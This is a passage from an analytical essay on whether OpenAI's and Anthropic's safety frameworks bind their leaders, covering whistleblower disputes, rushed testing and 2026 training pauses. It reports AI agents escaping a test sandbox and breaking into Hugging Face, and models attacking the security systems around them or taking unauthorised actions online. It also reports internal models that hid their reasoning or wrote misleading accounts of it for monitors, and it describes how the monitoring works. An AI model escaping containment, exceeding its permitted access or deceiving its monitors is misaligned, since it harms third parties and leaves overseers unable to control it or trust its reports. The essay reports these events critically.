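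Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement clauses on a smaller scale. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had included them, and that some did not make clear whether signers could disclose them. He promised that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. Three months later the company added a version of this promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which says that no non-disparagement clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. This protects the people best placed to notice if leaders break the policy's other rules.

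### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed anonymously. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported that the signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements that blocked them from voicing concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

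In the text, which VentureBeat printed in full, they asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned equity because of it.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
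- Companies would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

A company gives up the most under the last principle because it lets the employee decide whether the other channels have failed. OpenAI could reasonably object that a mistaken employee might reveal a technique that helps a rival or a criminal. But without the last principle, a company can satisfy the other three by listening to concerns and doing nothing about them.

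Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* sympathized with the letter's signatories but found the safety argument a little tedious, because the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The letter was vague about what they had seen. Their fear looks less speculative since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

### Internal channels

OpenAI later published its Raising Concerns Policy. Employees can take a concern to a manager, to the human resources or legal departments, or to an anonymous hotline. The company promises not to retaliate, and its confidentiality rules do not prevent reports to government agencies. Employees use the same policy to report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework, though overruling the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is not considered a violation. The policy does not adopt the fourth principle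 in the letter.

Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation when they anonymously report breaches of its policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, staff can take it to one or more directors instead. This matters because the officer helps decide on releases and would otherwise judge complaints about his own decisions. Neither company regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happened to them, so outsiders cannot tell how well the channels work.

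Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, says he was punished for going to the directors. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* relayed a report that he and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, were fired in April 2024 after an internal power struggle. It described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises the account that Aschenbrenner himself gave two months later. He had refused to sign the 2023 staff letter demanding that the board resign. He later wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The company reprimanded him for sharing it. He says that when it dismissed him, someone told him he would have kept his job if he had not shared the memo.

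OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming paper he had shared with three outside researchers. The company later said that his concerns had not led to his dismissal. Each side has an interest in its version. If Aschenbrenner's is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee for giving the directors information they needed to supervise the chief executive.

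### The OpenAI exits of 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote the company's stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". By August he had left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists him among several recent departures, along with Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had also left after less than a year.

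The article does not give their reasons, and none of the four appears to have made a public complaint about safety. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause some of its work, but his prediction does not explain why these four left.

OpenAI was also replacing many senior managers as it prepared to go public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes those changes mainly to strategy, but the executives it mentions ran the business side, such as the chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer. Applying that explanation to Heidecke would be as speculative as assuming he left in protest. Three people with long experience of the company's safety work left within a few months, and their successors had to learn the job while the company dealt with its worst security incident.

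Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's “Adult Mode”* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired her in January of that year after accusing her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she denies. Her dispute was over a consumer product, so it has little to do with the catastrophic risks that frameworks cover. But her firing, like the later dismissals, left colleagues with the question of whether the company had given the real reason.

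### Is there still a Preparedness team?

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", but the newspaper did not withdraw its report.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the two sides agree on most of the facts. Senior staff within existing teams now handle biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and self-improving AI, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is mostly about whether several specialists who share a manager still make up a team.

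This arrangement may help a biosecurity specialist who works beside the people building biological tools notice a danger sooner. Constantin thinks the drawback is that no single team now has the whole picture. Jain may be able to provide it, and the SAG still reviews the evidence before a release. But the December 2023 framework had given one dedicated team the job of running evaluations and compiling the results for the SAG. Leaders could break up that work without changing any capability threshold or release rule, so the framework does little to protect the people who produce the evidence it relies on.

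### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in as an outside investigator. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that she coined the word "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

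The investigation reportedly began with a press leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model, that improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's security team then called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages.

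OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns or speaking out. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes a company statement praising their willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI agreed with their recommendations and said it was close to signing contracts with outside safety assessors.

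The company also had reason to worry about security. A few weeks earlier, police had arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room. If the designs of powerful models leaked, a careless or hostile developer could copy them, which safety staff should want to prevent. Disappearing messages make it impossible to check afterwards what someone shared, so a company could dismiss people for using them even if it shared all their beliefs about AI.

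In a four-page letter, the three researchers denied giving The Information its story and said they had dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and had checked in with his managers, and that OpenAI's directors and executives had supported his work on keeping models' reasoning visible. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account of his last day, in which the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him and a guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak, who wrote that "talking to METR was my job," says OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that he was fired over the way he communicated with METR.

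Wang says the company gave her a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects staff who raise concerns. Employers often keep quiet about dismissals to protect the people involved, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI gave the three themselves so little detail. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. OpenAI may have declined because it feared a lawsuit or had no strong case. The researchers did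 not respond to NPR's interview requests, and they did not explain in their denials what the disappearing messages contained.

All three had posted in September about pacing or other safety concerns, but the evidence does not establish retaliation. Settling the motive would require knowing whether OpenAI would have dismissed an employee who handled information in the same way but had never campaigned for outside scrutiny. OpenAI holds the records that could answer this, and no outside body appears to have reviewed them.

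Whatever the motive for the dismissals, staff who work with outside evaluators have seen colleagues lose their jobs and do not know exactly which behaviour to avoid, so they may decide it is safest to say less. Korbak and his colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow the access it gives outside auditors. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

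In a letter of 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the letter gave OpenAI two weeks to explain what the three people it had dismissed had shared and why that justified firing them. Members of a minority party cannot compel an answer by letter, and whistleblower law may not cover a dispute over company confidentiality rules.

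### Fear among people who stay

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, worked on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, and was not a safety leader. He said AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and was particularly worried about AI systems that could improve themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reports that Coxon's posts on X drew millions of views and responses from members of Congress.

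Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic after Coxon resigned, although they broadly agreed about the risk. They may have differed on whether a careful person can do more good inside the company or outside it. Coxon's statement is important evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but it has little bearing on whether the company's policy binds its leaders, because he did not describe a time when they overruled a safety finding.

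It is a good sign that Hubinger could say something alarming in public shortly before Anthropic sold shares. But this was not a hard test of the company's tolerance for dissent, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has issued similar warnings. A researcher who publicly opposed a particular launch would be taking a bigger risk.

By November, the fear had spread well beyond the people resigning. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to restrict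 future models to internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

Mills's sources mostly discussed the technology, but a few also feared that their leaders would choose profits over safety and had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These sources have knowledge that outsiders lack, but they were predicting what executives would do, and the article does not describe a case in which an executive chose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. It added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

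### How much the testimony can prove

People who resign in protest are a self-selected group, and nearly everyone at these companies stays. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board. But employees who stay are not necessarily satisfied. Over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for a slower pace, according to NPR, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs. People can stay because they trust their leaders, hope to influence them, or own shares that a stock-market listing could make very valuable.

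People who leave have interests too. Some join rivals, and others build a career on their criticism. Their claims are most useful when they are specific and someone else supports them. Leike's complaint about computing power meets that standard because Fortune's sources described the refusals independently. The complaints from Kokotajlo and Brundage about publishing are also fairly strong. All three described decisions in which others in the company could refuse what safety staff wanted. However, their complaints concern resources and speech, while safety frameworks mostly regulate the training and release of models.

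No one who left has publicly described a case in which OpenAI's leaders rejected a finding by the SAG, or Anthropic's chief executive overrode the Responsible Scaling Officer. Public testimony cannot show whether such cases never happened, happened but stayed confidential, or were avoided because reviewers softened their advice, knowing what the leaders wanted.

The most direct account of leaders refusing a safety request comes from people who had not resigned. The House Democrats wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to be quick to keep the models on schedule. OpenAI did not mention the warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar.

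The public learned of this account through a newspaper and then a letter from politicians critical of the company, so details may have been lost. But it includes a specific request, a refusal and a commercial reason for refusing, and the later break-in suggests the two employees were right to worry. They asked for a precaution during testing, before the SAG would review a model for release. OpenAI introduced close monitoring in August, after its agents had broken into another company.

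## What companies did when safety work threatened the schedule

OpenAI executives reportedly refused closer monitoring because testing had to stay on schedule. The same trade-off comes up before every launch, as good safety tests take time and a bad result means more work. Since 2024, reporters and the companies have made several of these decisions public. In some cases a company kept its launch date and rushed the safety work or reported it late. In others it gave up weeks of research or held back a finished model.

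Such restraint is not evidence that a safety document binds leaders unless a rule in the document required the delay. Leaders who wait because of an accident or their own judgment may be acting well, but their successors don't have to do the same.

### GPT-4o's nine days of testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. GPT-4o was the first major model the company released under its Preparedness Framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the team had completed the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them.

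The Wall Street Journal gave more detail in September 2024. Its sources said executives wanted to launch before Google's event and gave safety staff nine days. The staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results, which relied on incomplete data and suggested the model was safe enough to release. The sources said a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change what people believe.

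A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company published the system card in August, three months after the launch. In it, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, by a small margin, and "low" for the other risks it tracked. Its framework at the time allowed it to release any model that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so the launch could have gone ahead even if staff had found the persuasion result beforehand.

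OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set no minimum time for testing, so executives could cut it to nine days without breaking a rule. That probably did little harm with GPT-4o. But a team without time to check its work may miss a high risk score, and a release rule based on those scores works only if they are accurate.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late safety report

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the most capable models in the world, on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, with the release. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. She said the company had already tested the model for safety.

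Google published a six-page model card three weeks after releasing the model. Experts told TechCrunch that the card had too little detail for anyone to check whether the company was keeping its public commitments, and it did not mention Google's own frontier safety framework. A fuller version at the end of April disclosed that the model had passed an early-warning level for helping with cyberattacks, but not the capability threshold itself.

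In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping those promises and had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing, though only after releasing it.

Neither Google's framework nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for publishing test results. The late report left outsiders unable to tell for weeks whether Google had followed its framework, though it did not make the launch more dangerous if Google tested the model in good time, as it says. Google also called the release experimental, although anyone could soon use the model in the Gemini app, and so decided for itself when its duty to report began.

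### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with much stronger hacking skills than its predecessors, but did not make it generally available. It gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Amodei later said the delay was one of the choices that had hurt the company commercially.

Anthropic also had a business reason to wait. It described the model as very expensive to serve and said it was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. It therefore gave up less revenue by waiting than it would have with a model that was cheaper to serve.

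No published rule required the restriction. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had no threshold for hacking ability, and Anthropic was still working on benchmarks for the latest cyber capabilities in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic's leaders decided the danger was serious enough to justify the restriction.

The public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Next Web describes it as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

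Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic considered the government's reason weak but complied because the government could enforce the order.

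### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a test that asks AI agents to write programs that exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox isolated from the outside world, but they got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face.

For the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on its products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It also had not monitored every test and training run in which a model used tools. In its August account, OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on major reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work because they could combine a capable model with tools and sensitive systems.

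OpenAI's later tests suggested that its normal product safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That may be right, but the company had chosen to run the evaluation without them, and its follow-up work also found a problem in how its models behaved. Staff modified the hardest ExploitGym tasks to give a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without safeguards, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to attack those systems in 56% of runs, while Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, never did.

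The framework had few rules for a situation like this. It required safeguards during development only at the Critical level and above, and OpenAI had rated its earlier models one level lower, at High. The accident happened during an internal test that OpenAI had not classed among its riskiest work.

OpenAI quickly stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each paused item to decide what could safely resume.

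### Astra and the August pauses

Astra had no part in the break-in, but within weeks it gave OpenAI a second reason to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security controls. |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Kept its largest planned run on hold. |
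| 28 August | Restarted the large run. |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. |

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so staff built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two previously unknown flaws along the way. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer when a hardened browser opened a single file.

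During the pause, engineers isolated model-written code more strictly. They separated risky work from the internet, so that an intruder in one system could not automatically reach the next. They also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat the safeguards.

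Monitoring adds 20% to the computing OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, so the company's total bill rises by less than 20%. OpenAI also reported that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) called this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

OpenAI planned to give the public a version of Astra with strong limits on cybersecurity work. A small group of testers would get the full abilities, followed by a wider programme for people who defend computer systems. The company warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would have to catch many of the rest. OpenAI released the model that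 autumn as GPT-6 Astra.

### How much of this the framework required

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. This is the best case so far for the view that a safety document can bind leaders. OpenAI had publicly described the Critical threshold before any of its models came near it. When one did, the company said so and paused the work that was not secure enough, even though it was still unsure about the model and could have waited for firmer results.

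The framework explains the restrictions on Astra better than it explains the two-week pause. OpenAI did not give dates for the pause but described it in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it must have started by 4 August, and OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on the night of the 6th. Company engineers also told a security conference that week that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the pause had followed the break-in and was meant to harden the systems used for training. This suggests that leaders had begun to slow down because of the accident, before the Critical rule applied.

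OpenAI gave reporters a slightly different account on 18 August. It said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that the incident had underlined how urgent they were. The company may already have been planning some of these changes, but it also had a reason to say so, because planned safeguards look better than ones prompted by a break-in.

OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in the same post that declared its safeguards sufficient. As a result, the framework's strictest rule, which halts development until the company has specified Critical safeguards, never applied to a model that OpenAI had formally rated Critical but not yet secured. A generous reading is that the company acted early and had finished the work by the time it was certain of the rating. But OpenAI also controls when it reaches a finding, and it restarted its largest run,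 intended for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing this finding.

Some of OpenAI's measures went further than any written rule. It now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training, and it monitors models below the Critical level, an approach it said "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. Leaders who had just seen their agents break into another company would probably have tightened security even without a framework. The framework mattered more for Astra. Nothing had gone wrong yet, and the framework gave the company a public definition of danger to measure the model against.

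Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future. OpenAI was less certain how long its caution would last. In August it began rewriting the framework that had helped slow the first model, and in September it held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's August position

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report and said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios described this as a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

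Anthropic argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause. But its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. In one case, an outside company had misconfigured the test environment and left the model connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test with its normal safeguards off.

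Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that its models had the wrong goals. It later retreated from that letter. The distinction matters because a company can fix a misconfigured test quickly, while a model that attacks strangers' computers whenever it can may need retraining.

By 1 September Anthropic had paused some training too. Like OpenAI, it asked METR to review its incidents. It moved teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria work much like a rule, because a manager impatient to restart has to show that the team met them. But Anthropic wrote these criteria after the incidents, and its policy had not required the pause.

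Anthropic had removed its pause commitment in February, while OpenAI still had its Critical rule. OpenAI paused first, and Anthropic spent the same two weeks explaining why it didn't need to. This is only weak evidence that a written rule changes behaviour, because OpenAI had also had the more embarrassing accident. A rule would have made Anthropic's August argument harder to defend only if it had covered hacking or incidents during tests, and Anthropic's old policy was mainly about other dangers.

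### The pacing letter and shared thresholds

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' July letter, called for a slower pace. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours of its publication. The other frontier developers joined them. Some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result of the letter. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked whether it was a success story and hoped the companies would next time act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

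The letter probably made pausing easier, since a company looks less foolish slowing down when its rivals have endorsed doing so. The letter is less clearly the reason for the decisions themselves, because both companies paused after their own models had broken into other people's systems. Axios noted that "pacing" is a milder word than pausing, and that neither company was stopping. Toner suggested a more demanding meaning for "pacing", in which companies take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard.

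In June Anthropic had repeated its argument against pausing alone and set out what a joint slowdown would require. Several well-funded developers in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic thought this would be very hard, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and whoever secretly carried on could take the lead.

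OpenAI later made a similar proposal, calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. It promised to start building them voluntarily with other laboratories, with or without government support. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence warranted "extreme caution".

A common threshold would remove the most defensible reason for weakening a framework, which is that a rival has already released something just as dangerous. It could also bind a chief executive more firmly than a company's own rule, because the company could not rewrite it alone. However, each company would still test its own models, at least at first, and Astra's case shows how much depends on when a company declares that a model has crossed a threshold. A company that suspected its rivals of delaying their findings would have a good excuse to delay its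 own.

In September, Amodei wrote under his own name in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had recently become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether Amodei was the right person to set the pace. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell its shares to the public. Anthropic would keep its lead if every company slowed down together.

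This criticism applies less to steps that a company takes alone, and Anthropic took some in November.

### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models. He also announced that it had separately delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Customers keep the models they already have (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

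Amodei wanted the time to better protect the company's model weights and improve alignment. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) lists some of the work: setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, cleaning up training data, and replacing outside software with the company's own.

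Amodei argued that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a footnote he added that Anthropic was continuing its smaller research projects, which would let it make up some, but far from all, of the lost time. As an experiment, the company also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

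*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates what these steps would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours an early pause in AI research and an international agreement. In the group's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay and a large pretraining run is only one source of progress.

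The 14-day wait looks more useful. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, the wait would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they come from a model whose assumptions other people would dispute.

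Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the size of the delay. Six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and still barely change when anyone builds a dangerous system. The effect on Anthropic's lead matters more for judging whether safety documents bind leadership, because it shows what leaders were willing to give up.

Even that cost is uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), and closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors may have been reacting to other news. Rumours were spreading that weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption with AI, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that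 they had restricted access to cryptographic findings. Still, shareholders did not punish the company for waiting.

None of the reports links the delay to the RSP. Amodei said the delay was not a response to any incident, or to a credible concern that one was coming, and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". In the essay, he calls the company's steps "voluntary and unilateral" and hopes to formalise them over time, which he would not need to do if the policy already required them.

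One clause in the RSP might have required a delay. In it, Anthropic promises to hold back if it has a clear lead and a model past its automated-research threshold. One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to reach twice the rate expected without AI's help. Some weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help accounted for much of the speed-up.

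METR's estimate compares this year with last year, while the threshold compares progress with and without AI, so the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It also covers only well-specified tasks. Even past the threshold, Anthropic would need clear evidence of a lead, and OpenAI was releasing comparable models. But the estimate was close enough to the policy's number that outsiders would benefit from knowing how Anthropic had applied its test. A delay under the clause would have lasted until the company could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, whereas the delay Amodei chose lasts until he is satisfied with progress.

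### Amodei's list of costly choices

In the November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. He linked to a long reply he had posted in October to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had asked, in effect, what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine concerns. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides.

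Four of Calvin's complaints concerned speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had agreed to buy $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to accelerate its research, and had Claude leading 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concerned its safety documents: the February rewrite of the RSP, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. The remaining three were the letter to Congress, a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

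Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He said the four complaints about speed concerned ordinary business that predated the call for pacing, and defended the changes to the safety documents as necessary for flexibility. He then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said helped safety and hurt the company commercially. It had supported California's Senate Bill 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version. It had put strict biological filters on its models, delayed Mythos, refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies, supported export controls on chips, fallen out with the US Department of War, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He wrote that these far outweighed Calvin's list.

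Mowshowitz accepts that these choices had substantial downsides, but he does not think they were schemes. He thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He expects Anthropic to be good enough only if the main problems of AI safety require no more than competence and care.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reply to the November essay, also attacks the strategy behind the list. Amodei concedes in a footnote that his race to the top still works to some extent when a company is behind, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could give up more of its lead than it has. He argues that the company's race for better practices also speeds up the race for more powerful AI, because rivals respond to both.

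Days before Anthropic's stock market listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company in September, spoke to them.

The lists give different pictures of Anthropic's character but more similar ones of what its documents do. Of the choices on Amodei's list, only the biological filters clearly followed from a rule the company had already written. The RSP required such safeguards, and Karnofsky credits it with getting them built. The policy does not cover lobbying for a state law, turning away customers or giving away stock, and it did not cover the restriction on Mythos. Calvin complains that the company removed from the policy its clearest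 promise to slow down.

Amodei's reply answers the charge that Anthropic's leaders will not make sacrifices for safety. Calvin's complaint about the RSP is that nobody else can make them do so, and the argument for flexibility is a defence of leaving that decision to the leaders.

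## Laws and outside auditors

Nobody outside Anthropic could have required most of the costly choices on Amodei's list. But since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to keep the promises in their own safety frameworks, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules. Under this approach, legislators don't have to write technical standards for a technology that changes every few months, and each company chooses how much to promise.

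### California's SB 53

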